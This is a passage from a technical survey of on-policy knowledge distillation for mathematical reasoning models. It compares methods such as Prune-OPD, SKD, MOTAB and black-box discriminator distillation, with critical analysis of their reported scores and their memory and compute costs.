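In *Prune-OPD*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cut off the part of the rollout where feedback is poor. During training they track the overlap between the teacher's and student's most probable tokens. When it falls sharply, they treat the student as having drifted, reduce the weight of all later scores and shorten the rollouts. When it stays high, they allow longer rollouts. *Flash-OPD* (2026) tested a version with an overlap threshold of 0.7 and a single length limit for all rollouts in a batch, which started at 1,024 tokens and changed during training.

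Yang, Guo and colleagues report that training took 37.6% to 68.0% less time in the cases where drift made the teacher's scores unreliable, while results on AMC (an easier contest than AIME), AIME and HMMT held steady or often improved. *Prefix-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a less favourable trade-off, with Prune-OPD training 2.41 and 4.13 times as fast in two settings but sometimes losing accuracy. The competing method in that paper has the student write several short openings and continues only those with high overlap.

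Both methods discard text where the student and teacher disagree, which includes many of the student's mistakes. This spares the student bad feedback, but it also removes the practice in continuing from mistakes that training on the student's own prefixes was meant to provide. Overlap may also miss loops, since both models can predict the same repeated word.

### Training the teacher on the student's mistakes

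Zhang, Zhang and colleagues train the teacher to continue from the student's reasoning before distillation begins. They collect the student's rollouts, cut each at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length, and have the teacher finish them. They then train the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. Only the teacher's own tokens count in the update, so it doesn't learn to imitate the student's text. The adapted teacher stays fixed during ordinary on-policy distillation.

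| Teacher | Student | Teacher after 50% of a rollout, before and after adaptation | Student after OPD, original teacher | Student after OPD, adapted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Base | 28.9 → 49.9 | 31.5 | 35.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 37.1 → 43.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | – | 42.0 | 42.8 |

The Qwen3-4B result is the most informative because adaptation made this teacher 6.6 points worse at solving problems from scratch, yet its student improved by 3.8 points. Better problem-solving by the teacher cannot explain that gain, so the quality of its guidance on student-written prefixes evidently matters. For the first two pairs, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also trained the teacher with the same amount of reinforcement learning from complete problems, without student prefixes. Students of the teachers trained this way did worse than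 students of the adapted teachers.

The second pair is the one that failed in Li, Zuo and colleagues' experiments, and here the original teacher produced a gain of only 0.6 points. Adapting the teacher raised the gain to 3.7 points. This supports the suggestion that R1-Distill-7B was a poor teacher partly because it had never learned to recover from a small model's mistakes. Adaptation helped least with JustRL-1.5B, which already had practice with similar text.

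### A teacher that has seen the solution

Another way to keep a teacher from going wrong is to give it the answer. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student whose prompt also contains a solution to the problem. The teacher shares the student's style and has a solution to guide its predictions.

Kaur and colleagues tried this with five reasoning models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families, using 15,000 problems with full reference solutions. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 fell for all five, by between 0.8 points for OLMo-7B-Think and 6.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, which dropped from 37.2% to 30.8%. Further runs with Qwen3-1.7B separated the effect of the solution from that of the teacher.

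| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, shown the solution | 35.0 |
| Copy of the student, shown the solution | 30.8 |

The larger teacher helped the students, but it stopped helping once it was shown the solution. All the runs trained on rollouts of at most 4,096 tokens, so the short rollouts alone cannot explain the losses. The losses appeared mainly when the students were allowed to think for a long time. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the self-distilled students matched or beat the original models, but with a limit of 32,000 to 38,000 they were level or behind, and their answers were much shorter.

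The probable reason is that a teacher given the solution has little need to hesitate. Kaur and colleagues counted the positions in a rollout where the teacher's most likely next token had a probability below 25%, which they treat as forks between lines of reasoning. Showing Qwen3-4B the solution cut the median share of these positions from about 8.3% to 3.5%. When the student began to reconsider with a word such as "wait" or "hmm", the score from a teacher without the solution favoured the word, while the score from a teacher with it opposed the word. After training, the students checked, backtracked and hedged less often, even allowing for their shorter answers.

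Training with a teacher that sees the worked solution would lower the repair rate r in the two-state model from the theory section. A student that rechecks a correct line wastes a few tokens, but the same habit lets it catch a dropped sign. The teacher penalises the habit because the solution already shows which lines are right. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage. Switching off the long reasoning phase during training also did less damage, leaving Qwen3-4B's accuracy at 59.0%, compared with 59.1% before.

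## Can teacher and student write the training solutions together?

Traces written by the teacher contain none of the student's mistakes, but traces written by the student may contain so many that the teacher gives poor feedback on them. As a compromise, several methods have both models write parts of the same training text. These methods differ mainly in how much of the student's error they leave in.

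### Scheduled sampling and ImitKD

Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, trains a network on prefixes that mix the true words of a text with words the network has just generated. It uses no teacher model. Each word in the prefix is chosen at random from the two sources, and the chance of keeping the true word starts at about 100% and falls during training. On image captions, the method raised BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A network that always continued its own words during training scored 11.2, and drawing once per caption instead of once per word did about as badly.

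Scheduled sampling trains the network to predict the next word of the original caption, whatever word the network has put into the prefix. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that the method therefore fails to recover the true distribution even with unlimited data. Suppose half of all captions read "one dog" and half read "two dogs", and the network always writes the first word itself. It will often write "one" where the caption has "two" and then train to predict "dogs", so it ends up giving "dog" and "dogs" 50% each after either word. If the prefix keeps the true word half the time, the right ending gets 75%. Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling did well in practice because training stopped before the network converged to the wrong distribution.

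The same thing would happen in mathematics. If the student writes 2x + 6 = −4 where the training text has −2x + 6 = −4, scheduled sampling still trains it to write −2x = −10 on the next line, which does not follow from the student's equation.

A teacher model solves this problem because it can predict a next token after any prefix. *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called ImitKD that uses a teacher in this way. Each training example is either a text from the dataset or one written by the student, and the proportion of student-written texts grows during training. At every position, the student learns from either the teacher's most probable next token or its full next-token probabilities. Students trained this way scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher on translation and summarisation than students trained without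 a teacher. Mixing whole texts had failed for Bengio and colleagues, but it probably worked here because the teacher's targets fit what the student wrote.

Before training, Lin and colleagues checked that the teacher could continue the student's text. The student alone scored 28.6 on a translation test and the teacher alone scored 33.8. When the teacher completed translations that the student had started, the score was 31.4, about halfway between the two. But these texts were single sentences, and a student has far more chances to make mistakes in a competition solution.

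### Replacing what the teacher would not write

ImitKD leaves all the errors in the student's texts. Speculative knowledge distillation (SKD), which Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Speculative Knowledge Distillation*, removes the worst ones while the student is writing:

1. The student proposes the next five tokens.
2. The teacher computes its own probabilities for all five positions in one pass.
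3. If a proposed token is not among the teacher's 25 most probable, the software discards it and everything after it, and draws a replacement from the teacher's probabilities.
4. The student continues from there.
5. Once the text is finished, the student trains to match the teacher's probabilities at every position.

Early in training, the teacher replaces many of the student's tokens, so the text resembles the teacher's own. As the student improves, the teacher replaces fewer tokens, and the method becomes ordinary on-policy distillation (OPD).

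The acceptance rule is lenient. The teacher's top 25 includes every token it gives a probability above 4%, because fewer than 25 tokens can each exceed that. In the worked example of one OPD step, the teacher gave the dropped minus sign 5%, so SKD would leave the slip in the text. SKD filters out tokens the teacher would almost never write and keeps plausible mistakes, which are probably the ones a student most needs to practise on.

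Xu and colleagues tested SKD on short tasks, including GSM8K word problems, with 7-billion-parameter teachers. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved, with and without SFT on 1,000 solutions before distillation.

| Training method | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, SFT first | Qwen2, 0.5 billion | Qwen2, SFT first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities on reference solutions | 22.5 | 22.0 | 35.0 | 31.9 |
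| OPD | 25.3 | 28.8 | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| SKD | 29.1 | 29.2 | 36.6 | 33.4 |

SKD beat OPD by 3.8 and 2.7 points when the students started without SFT, but by only 0.4 and 1.2 points when they had SFT first. The pattern was stronger in translation from Assamese, a language the Gemma student handled badly at first. Without SFT, OPD scored 36.1 and SKD scored 75.3, while with SFT they scored 74.6 and 75.0. One of the texts the Qwen2 student generated for OPD training was almost entirely the phrase "in the past" repeated. Much of SKD's benefit therefore comes from protecting a weak student from its own worst text, and a round of SFT provides much of the same protection.

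For long reasoning, Wang and colleagues used a version of SKD that judges whole steps instead of tokens. Let p_T be the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities for the tokens in a step, and p_S the same for the student. The software accepts the student's step if

p_T > β × p_S

and otherwise has the teacher write a replacement. The factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how strict the test is. Suppose that a step has 12 tokens and that the two models agree on all of them except the dropped sign, which the student gives 30% and the teacher 5%. The teacher's mean is then 86% of the student's, so the step passes with β = 0.8 and fails with β = 1. One wrong token counts for little in a long step, even if it ruins the answer.

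### Letting the teacher finish the answer

Yan and colleagues ended the training of their 4-billion-parameter student with a stage that keeps much longer stretches of the student's text. They took the student's answers that had reached the length limit, which was 1.5 times the length of the teacher's solution, and cut each one at a random point in its second half. The student's part was therefore at least three-quarters as long as the teacher's entire solution. The teacher then wrote the rest. Of 15,000 answers completed this way, 12,700 passed the quality filters.

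This approach needs only a teacher that can continue a given text, so the two models can have different tokenizers. However, it doesn't locate the student's mistake, so the teacher may take over before the error or long after it. If the teacher takes over after the error, it has to continue from a flawed prefix and may be subject to reversed exposure bias.

In a smaller experiment, Yan and colleagues started from a student trained on 50,000 teacher solutions and added 7,700 of these mixed answers. The loss covered the whole text in one version and only the teacher's part in the other.

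| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 teacher solutions | 83.3 | 74.2 |
| Mixed answers added, loss on the whole text | 83.3 | 74.8 |
| Mixed answers added, loss on the teacher's part only | 80.8 | 72.3 |

Adding the mixed answers left the AIME 2024 score unchanged and raised the AIME 2025 score by 0.6 points, or about 12 of the student's 1,920 answers (64 attempts at each of 30 problems). Random sampling alone could give the difference between two such scores a standard error of up to 1.4 points. The same training run also added 20,000 more teacher solutions, and no student was trained on those alone, so even a clear gain could have come from either addition.

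The difference between the two ways of computing the loss is harder to dismiss. Excluding the student's part from the loss lowered scores by 2.5 points on both exams, even though both versions trained on the same texts. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that training on the student's own text helps.

In the full training pipeline, where the student had already learned from far more teacher solutions, the mixed stage added 0.8 points on AIME 2024 and 0.3 on AIME 2025. Scores on two coding tests and a science test also rose by 0.3 to 0.9 points. Gains on all five tests suggest a real improvement, but a very small one for a student that was already strong.

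### Going back before the mistake

MOTAB, the method of Wang and colleagues, also keeps the student's flawed text, but it tries to locate the error and shows the teacher only the text before it. The result is a fixed dataset for ordinary SFT. For each problem, the software does the following:

1. The student writes one step, which ends at the first full stop followed by a blank line.
2. The teacher gives the step a score V, the geometric mean of its probabilities for the tokens.
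3. The software compares V with a threshold γ = γ₀ × e^(−αH). H is the entropy of the teacher's next-token probabilities just before the step, estimated from its 20 most probable tokens, and γ₀ and α are settings. An unsure teacher makes H large and the threshold low. If αH is 0.2, for example, the threshold is 82% of γ₀.
4. If V is at least γ, the student writes the next step.
5. If V is below γ, the software looks back over the trace for the step at which V fell most sharply from one step to the next, counting only falls from a step that had passed its own threshold.
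6. The teacher writes a new solution from the text just before that step to the end.
7. The training trace consists of everything the student wrote, up to and including the flagged step, then the word "However", then the teacher's text.

A trace that never falls below the threshold goes into the dataset as the student wrote it. The procedure does not check final answers, so the dataset can include wrong solutions if the teacher rates every step as plausible.

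In one of the paper's examples, the student must find how many women are in first class on a ship with 300 passengers, where 75% of the passengers are women and 15% of the women travel first class. The student calculates that 15% of 225 is 33.75. Its first two steps score 0.74 and 0.67, above their thresholds of 0.51 and 0.50. The next step, about how to interpret a fraction of a person, scores 0.42 and is flagged because its threshold is 0.49. The largest fall in score, 0.25, is at this step, so the teacher continues from the text just before it.

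The teacher repeats the calculation, gets 33.75 again and concludes that there is no whole-number answer, offering 34 in case the question allows rounding. The student's arithmetic was right, and the correction changes no numbers. In the earlier example with the minimum of x² − 2x, three successive steps score 0.86, 0.61 and 0.41. Only the last score is below its threshold, but the score falls most at the second step, so the teacher goes back one step further.

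Both examples are flagged because the teacher would have written something else, but a real mistake can easily pass the check. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 5% to the dropped sign and 90% to each of the other 11 tokens in the step. The step then scores 0.71, well above the thresholds in the examples. A paragraph of hesitation lowers the score much more than one wrong symbol does.

The examples also do not match the settings in the rest of the paper. They use thresholds of 0.51 and 0.58, but the threshold can never exceed γ₀, and the largest γ₀ that Wang and colleagues list is 0.5. The student scored highest on AIME 2025 with γ₀ = 0.3, and at that setting steps with scores of 0.41 and 0.42 would both have passed.

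### MOTAB's scores

The main experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and two teachers. The training set had only 800 problems, with five traces for each. The comparison methods include the step-level version of SKD with β = 0.8, its best setting on average, and a version of ImitKD that chooses at random between the student and the teacher for each step. The original ImitKD mixes whole texts, so these results do not show how it would perform. The table gives pass@1.

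| Method | AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B teacher | AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B teacher | AIME 2024, gpt-oss-120b teacher | AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher traces | 21.25 | 24.17 | 43.33 | 37.50 |
| ImitKD, by steps | 24.17 | 20.00 | 44.17 | 37.92 |
| SKD, by steps | 24.17 | 27.50 | 46.66 | 45.00 |
| MOTAB | 34.17 | 31.67 | 47.08 | 47.50 |

With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, MOTAB beats SFT by 12.9 points on AIME 2024, or 31 of 240 answers, too large a gap to be sampling noise. With gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, it beats SFT by 3.8 points and SKD by one answer. Changing the teacher made a larger difference than any method of mixing teacher and student text, since SFT scored 22 points higher on AIME 2024 with gpt-oss-120b than with Qwen3-32B.

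The abstract reports an average improvement of roughly 3% but does not specify the comparison. The results section reports a gain of more than 7% over SKD with the Qwen3-32B teacher, and the corresponding gain with gpt-oss-120b is 2.5 points. The averages behind the 7% and 2.5-point figures count each AIME exam three times, as pass@8, pass@4 and pass@1 from the same eight attempts.

It is unclear whether any of these students improved. Yan and colleagues, who started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, report that it scored 47.4% on AIME 2025 before distillation. Compared with that baseline, SFT on Qwen3-32B's traces cut the score in half, MOTAB lowered it by about 16 points, and MOTAB with gpt-oss-120b left it unchanged. The two groups may have tested under different conditions, such as different limits on answer length, and Wang and colleagues give no score for the student before distillation.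 But if the comparison is fair, MOTAB's main advantage in this experiment was that it harmed the student less than SFT on a small dataset. Yan and colleagues' student reached 74.2% after training on 50,000 solutions written entirely by gpt-oss-120b.

Using more training problems did not change the comparison much. With 10,000 problems and one trace for each, SFT scored 25.4% on AIME 2024, SKD 32.9% and MOTAB 35.0%. MOTAB's gain over SFT depended on the student. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the gain on AIME 2024 was 12.5 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 10.4% on that test after either method, but on AIME 2025 it scored 7.9% with MOTAB and 4.6% with SFT.

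With an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, MOTAB did about as well as top-k OPD, leading it on AIME 2024 by two answers out of 240. MOTAB scored 33.8% on that exam, compared with 26.7% for the mixed-policy method of Yan and colleagues and 20.4% for step-level SKD. When MOTAB used the much stronger Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the same student scored only 22.1%, which again suggests that a larger teacher is not always better for a small student.

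Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 4-billion-parameter student and the Qwen3-32B teacher.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 34.17 | 31.67 | 85.60 |
| Same threshold everywhere | 32.50 | 29.16 | 84.00 |
| Teacher corrects the flagged step without going back | 30.83 | 27.91 | 82.80 |
| Student's flawed text removed | 32.08 | 29.58 | 83.60 |

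Every removal lowered every score, but the AIME differences are four to nine answers out of 240, and chance in sampling could account for any one of them. The last row is the most relevant to exposure bias, because in that version the training solutions never contain the student's own mistake followed by a correction, only its own acceptable steps followed by the teacher's ending. That version still beat SFT by 10.8 points on AIME 2024, so practice in recovering from mistakes accounts for about 2 of the 13 points that MOTAB gained.

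### Training on one's own mistakes

A stitched trace contains steps that the student should not write again. If the SFT loss covers the whole trace, it raises the probability of those steps along with the correction. Wang and colleagues' formula for MOTAB's loss leaves out the flagged step but includes all the accepted ones, even those after the point the teacher went back to. But they describe the training itself as ordinary SFT on the assembled traces and don't mention masking.

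Training on the student's own errors may do less harm than it seems. Suppose that at the crucial point in the equation the student writes "−2x" 60% of the time, "2x" 30% and something else 10%, and then trains on whatever it wrote. Each time it wrote "2x", the update pushes the logit of "2x" up by 0.7, and each time it wrote anything else, the update pushes it down by 0.3. Over many traces the average push is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0, so training on a fair sample of its own text leaves the student unchanged on average. The correction after "However" still has an effect, because the student would rarely have written it. In the two-state model from the theory section, such data would raise the repair rate r and leave the error rate e about the same.

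The cancellation depends on a fair sample. If the dataset contained only the traces with the slip, every update would make the slip more likely. MOTAB adds all of the student's traces, flagged or not, so its sample is reasonably fair. Yan and colleagues used only answers that ran too long, so their data over-represents anything that tends to make answers long. A sampling temperature below 1 also biases the sample, because the student's most likely choices then appear more often than their actual probabilities would predict.

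The same reasoning may explain the masking result. If the loss on the student's own text mainly keeps the student close to its current behavior, removing it lets 7,700 teacher endings pull a good student further from what it already does well. This would also fit MOTAB's smaller losses compared with SFT, because part of MOTAB's training text comes from the student. Neither group tested this explanation. Two simple checks would be to mask the student's text in MOTAB and to add ordinary student traces, without corrections, to SFT.

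What the student learns from "However" also depends on whether the steps before it were wrong. In both of the paper's examples the flagged step was correct, so the trace trains the student to abandon sound reasoning and start again. The teacher wrote its text without seeing the flagged step, so the text never explains what went wrong. The student therefore gets more practice in switching to a better line of reasoning than in diagnosing errors.

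### Rewriting the student's trace

A teacher can also rewrite the student's whole solution. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* does this to shorten reasoning. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student solves a problem, and an 8-billion-parameter teacher condenses the trace under instructions to keep everything useful and add nothing new. The student then trains to match the teacher's probabilities along the condensed text. In a check on 100 problems, the rewriting removed 93% of the tokens. The original and condensed versions of a trace scored 0.81 for similarity in meaning, compared with 0.17 for traces of different problems.

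The table compares the trained students on AIME.

| Training | AIME 2024, pass@4 | Tokens | AIME 2025, pass@4 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 16,800 | 53.3 | 17,700 |
| Off-policy distillation | 70.0 | 22,900 | 53.3 | 21,900 |
| OPD | 73.3 | 20,900 | 53.3 | 21,900 |
| Distillation on condensed student traces | 73.3 | 13,400 | 56.7 | 12,900 |

The condensed traces gave the same accuracy as OPD on AIME 2024 with about a third fewer tokens, and led to one more solved problem on AIME 2025. Both standard methods made the student's answers longer. However, pass@4 is a poor measure of how reliable a single attempt is, and condensing a trace removes most of the checking and backtracking that a student could learn from. The teacher also doesn't correct wrong solutions, and the paper acknowledges that the method never checks correctness, so a student may train on a concise version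 of its own mistake.

Wu and colleagues reverse the roles and have the student rewrite the teacher's trace, so the training text is still based on the teacher's solution.

### Teachers that provide only text

SKD and MOTAB need the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. Yan and colleagues note that developers of proprietary models typically do not offer these. *SODA* (2026) describes this restriction as normal when the teacher is a model such as GPT-5 or Claude, and SFT on the teacher's answers as the default response. According to *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), an on-policy alternative has to extract guidance from the teacher's text and apply it to answers the current student wrote.

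A developer can get such guidance in several ways. The teacher can write out a score for each of the student's answers, or its answers can serve as the basis for a list of grading criteria for each problem. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, instead train a second model, the discriminator, to tell the two models' answers apart. It reads a problem and an answer and returns one number, D. Its loss for a pair of answers is

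−log σ( D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer) )

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the teacher's answer gets the higher score. The student then uses D as its reward in reinforcement learning and tries to write answers that the discriminator scores highly. The two models take turns, so the discriminator keeps adapting to the student's latest text.

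When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 training steps and began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were unlike the teacher's. When they kept updating it, training remained stable for thousands of steps. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also gives the discriminator some of the student's older answers, while the student trains only on new ones.

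Ye and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on 200,000 chat prompts with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, raising its score from 50.0 to 52.1 on a chat test graded by GPT-4o. SFT on the same teacher's answers raised the score to 50.6, and the teacher itself scored 51.7. The SFT student matched the teacher's short phrases more closely but scored lower.

The results come from answers of at most 1,536 tokens, and the method gives each answer a single score. A 20,000-token competition solution would also get one score, which would not directly show the student which line contained an error such as a dropped minus sign. The discriminator's score also measures resemblance to the teacher, so a wrong solution in the teacher's style could score well. For hard mathematics, a teacher that finishes the student's partial answers gives more specific guidance and still requires only text.

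## What does on-policy correction cost in memory and computing time?

Having the teacher score every token puts more load on the hardware than having it finish a student's partial answer, which only requires generating text. To score tokens, the software has to compare both models' probabilities along the whole rollout. Wang and colleagues, who developed MOTAB, call large-scale on-policy distillation (OPD) highly inefficient in practice, but the Qwen team reported that OPD took a tenth of the GPU time of reinforcement learning. Both can be right, because Wang and colleagues have in mind a comparison with training on a fixed set of stored text, while reinforcement learning needs fresh rollouts just as OPD does.

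### The logits of one trace

At every position, a model computes one logit for each token in its vocabulary. In Wang and colleagues' OPD experiment, a rollout could run to 32,768 tokens and the vocabulary had about 152,000 entries:

32,768 × 152,000 ≈ 5 billion logits

At two bytes each, the logits for one model and one trace take 10 GB. The full-vocabulary loss needs the student's logits, the teacher's logits and a gradient for each student logit, which together take 30 GB. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes computing the KL at four bytes per number, which would double the total to 60 GB. The GPUs in many of these experiments have 80 GB, which must also hold the student's parameters and the optimizer state.

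Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using the top-k loss with 32 tokens per position. Storing a two-byte probability and a four-byte label for each of those tokens takes about 6 MB per trace.

### How many tokens per position are enough?

Li, Zuo and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost when the loss covers fewer tokens. They trained R1-Distill-1.5B with JustRL-1.5B, the teacher that had worked well before, and computed the loss on the student's 1, 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens at each position. Another run used the sampled-token loss. Using more than 4 tokens barely improved average accuracy on three contests, and the sampled-token loss did about as well as the larger sets. Only the top-1 run was clearly worse. Training was smooth with 16 or 64 tokens, but in the run with 4, the overlap between teacher and student dipped late in training.

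A loss computed on one sampled token can work when a loss computed on only the most probable token does not, because sampling eventually covers the alternatives. In the equation from the first section, the sampled-token loss scores the slip "2x" in 30% of the rollouts that reach that point. A top-1 loss uses only the more probable "−2x", so it never scores the slip.

The top-1 result is also puzzling, because the top-k formula in the paper always gives a loss of zero when only one token is kept. The rescaling gives that token a probability of exactly 1 under both models. The top-1 run did change the student, so it must have used some other loss, and its failure is weak evidence about the formula.

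*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) adds a correction for the tokens that a top-k loss drops. It treats all of them as one extra token whose probability is whatever remains. In the equation, keeping only "−2x" leaves a remainder of 0.4 for the student and 0.1 for the teacher, so the loss is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31

The full-vocabulary value is 0.36. The remainder captures most of the disagreement, although it cannot show that "2x" is the token to blame.

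Li, Zuo and colleagues ran this test on one pair of closely related models. If a teacher often gives higher probability to words outside the student's top 4, training might need a larger set, and nobody has shown that one sampled token is enough in that case.

Keeping few tokens also saves less memory than one would expect from the 6 MB figure. Turning a logit into a probability requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, so the student has to compute all 152,000 logits even to score one token. *OPRD* (2026), which proposes matching the models' internal representations instead of their probabilities, found that a version of OPD using one token per position still needed 30.2 GB of extra memory per GPU during updates on 16,384-token rollouts. Three full matrices at four bytes per number would take about that much, if each GPU handled one rollout and the vocabulary had 152,000 entries.

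### Computing the full loss in pieces

The KL for a trace is a sum over positions, so a program can compute it in pieces instead of holding the whole logit matrix in memory. It can compute the logits for 1,024 positions, add their part of the loss to the total, discard the logits and repeat this for the next 1,024. The logits in memory then take 0.3 GB per matrix instead of 10 GB. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this method for the reverse KL. The program has to compute the discarded logits again for the update, which adds one extra calculation of the output layer for each piece, according to *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026).

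*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) divides the vocabulary, instead of the positions, into chunks and keeps only running totals for each position. This gives the exact full-vocabulary KL.

Developers use a similar trick to move the teacher's predictions between machines. Instead of the logits, they send the final hidden state, a much shorter list of numbers that the model multiplies by a fixed matrix, called the output head, to compute the logits. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a 32,768-token trace takes 0.27 GB. The training machine stores one copy of the teacher's output head, about 1.2 GB at that width, and rebuilds the logits when it needs them. The Beam report attributes the same approach to DeepSeek-V4.

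Such methods make it practical to use the full vocabulary. *LoongSage* (2026), which describes a training system, compares full-vocabulary distillation from several teachers with reinforcement learning of the same 30-billion-parameter student on the same eight GPUs. Distillation raised peak memory by only about 17 GB per GPU. Only simple implementations therefore need the large logit matrices, and a developer can choose the full-vocabulary loss for its steadier gradients without needing several times the hardware. The memory for the teacher's own parameters is harder to avoid. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter teacher occupies 64 GB.

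### Where the time goes

A student generates its rollout one token at a time, and the GPU reads all of the student's parameters from memory for each token. For a 4-billion-parameter student, that is about 8 GB per token, or 160 TB for a 20,000-token rollout. Generating many rollouts in a batch lets them share each read, but the tokens within each rollout must still be generated in sequence.

The teacher scores the finished rollout in one parallel pass, so it reads its parameters once. Even for a 32-billion-parameter teacher, that is only 64 GB of data to read.

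Wang, Li and colleagues, who introduced Distilled RL, counted the passes each update needs. The table adds a row for SFT, derived from the definition of its loss.

| Method | Who writes the text | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher traces | Teacher, once before training | Student | Student |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Student, throughout training | Student and a reference model | Student |
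| OPD | Student, throughout training | Student and teacher | Student |

On this count, OPD only replaces the reference model with the teacher. Wang, Li and colleagues call the overhead marginal, and it is small for their 8-billion-parameter teacher and 4-billion-parameter student. Suppose a forward pass of the student takes 1 unit of computation, a backward pass takes 2, and the computation for a pass grows in proportion to the model's size. Reinforcement learning then takes 4 units per rollout, while OPD takes 5 with these models and 11 with a teacher eight times the student's size. Reinforcement learning can also omit the reference model, as Li, Zuo and colleagues did when training one of their teachers.

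The count leaves out generating the rollouts, which takes up most of OPD's computation and training time, according to Liu, Xu and colleagues' work on sparse supervision. The number and length of the rollouts therefore matter more than the teacher's pass, unless the teacher is very large. OPD has an advantage in the number of rollouts, since it worked with one per problem in a comparison where GRPO used eight.

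Shorter rollouts can also offset the time the teacher adds. A rollout that is 20% shorter cuts the student's generation, the teacher's scoring and the update by about 20% each. Wang, Li and colleagues timed the training of a 4-billion-parameter student and found that, after an early stage, each step of Distilled RL took less time than a step of reinforcement learning. The student had picked up its teacher's more concise style, and the shorter rollouts saved more time than the teacher's pass added.

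They did not report the same measurement for plain OPD, which can have the opposite effect, as it did in the experiment with condensed traces. A developer could choose a more concise teacher, but the student may then score lower. Wang, Li and colleagues trained two versions of the 8-billion-parameter teacher, one with a penalty for long answers. The two averaged 59.0% and 58.9% on ten mathematics tests, and the penalised version wrote about 14% less. Its student scored 56.9%, while the other teacher's student scored 59.0%.

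### Three to four hours per thousand traces

MOTAB and the step-level form of speculative knowledge distillation (SKD) use their extra memory and computing time before training, when the teacher and student write the traces together. The amounts differ mainly because the teacher writes a replacement for each rejected step in SKD but the whole rest of the solution in MOTAB.

Wang and colleagues argue that MOTAB saves time because its teacher steps in less often, but a single intervention can be long. Suppose MOTAB flags a step 4,000 tokens into a 10,000-token solution and the teacher goes back to token 3,500. The teacher then writes about 6,500 tokens. If SKD rejected a fifth of the student's text in the same solution, its teacher would write only 2,000 tokens, although in many short pieces.

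In practice the two methods took equally long, each needing 3 to 4 hours per 1,000 traces on eight A800 GPUs (24 to 32 GPU-hours), averaged over three settings. At that rate, the 4,000 traces in MOTAB's main training set would take 12 to 16 hours. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is slower than having a teacher write complete solutions, because the two models have to keep exchanging text.

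OPD needs more text than MOTAB, but a smaller model writes it. In Wang and colleagues' OPD run, the 1.7-billion-parameter student wrote five rollouts per problem in each of ten passes through the training set. If the run used the same 800 problems as the main experiments, the student wrote 40,000 rollouts, ten times the number of traces in MOTAB's dataset. Wang and colleagues claim that OPD takes much longer than MOTAB, but they support this only with argument and give no running time for OPD.

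### Fitting two models on the hardware

The components commonly take turns on the same GPUs. Wang and colleagues' OPD run worked this way, with only one component active at a time, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes the same arrangement on a limited GPU budget. At each change of stage, the software frees the idle component's memory or moves its contents elsewhere.

Sharing makes it possible to use several teachers. LoongSage keeps inactive teachers in the host computer's ordinary memory, which is far more plentiful than GPU memory. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes loading one specialist teacher at a time in this way. Its method also sends finished rollouts to the teacher while the student is still generating the others, so that a few very long rollouts do not delay all the scoring.

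A developer with more machines can run the teacher on separate ones. *DisaggKD* (2026) describes a system for distillation in general, in which no GPU holds parts of both models. Copies of the teacher run only forward passes and send hidden states to the machines that train the student, so each model can have as many machines as it needs. In OPD, however, the teacher's machines may sit idle while the student generates text, unless the system overlaps generation with the teacher's forward passes.

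### What the teacher has to provide

More hardware does not help if the teacher and student have different tokenizers. This is one reason Wang and colleagues compared MOTAB with OPD on a pair of Qwen3 models instead of using gpt-oss-120b, the teacher that had given them their best scores.

MOTAB works when the teacher and student come from different model families, because the teacher reads each step of the student's text in its own tokens. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, MOTAB scored 5.0% on AIME 2024 and 5.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 3.3% and 0.8% for SFT. These gains amount to 4 and 12 more correct answers out of 240, and the student still fails almost every problem.

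Access to the teacher also limits which methods can be used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most frontier models do not expose their logits. Sampled-token OPD needs the teacher's probability for one particular token at each position, and a top-k loss needs several. The hidden-state method requires running the teacher's parameters, so the teacher must be the developer's own model or one with downloadable weights.

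### Stored traces and stale rollouts

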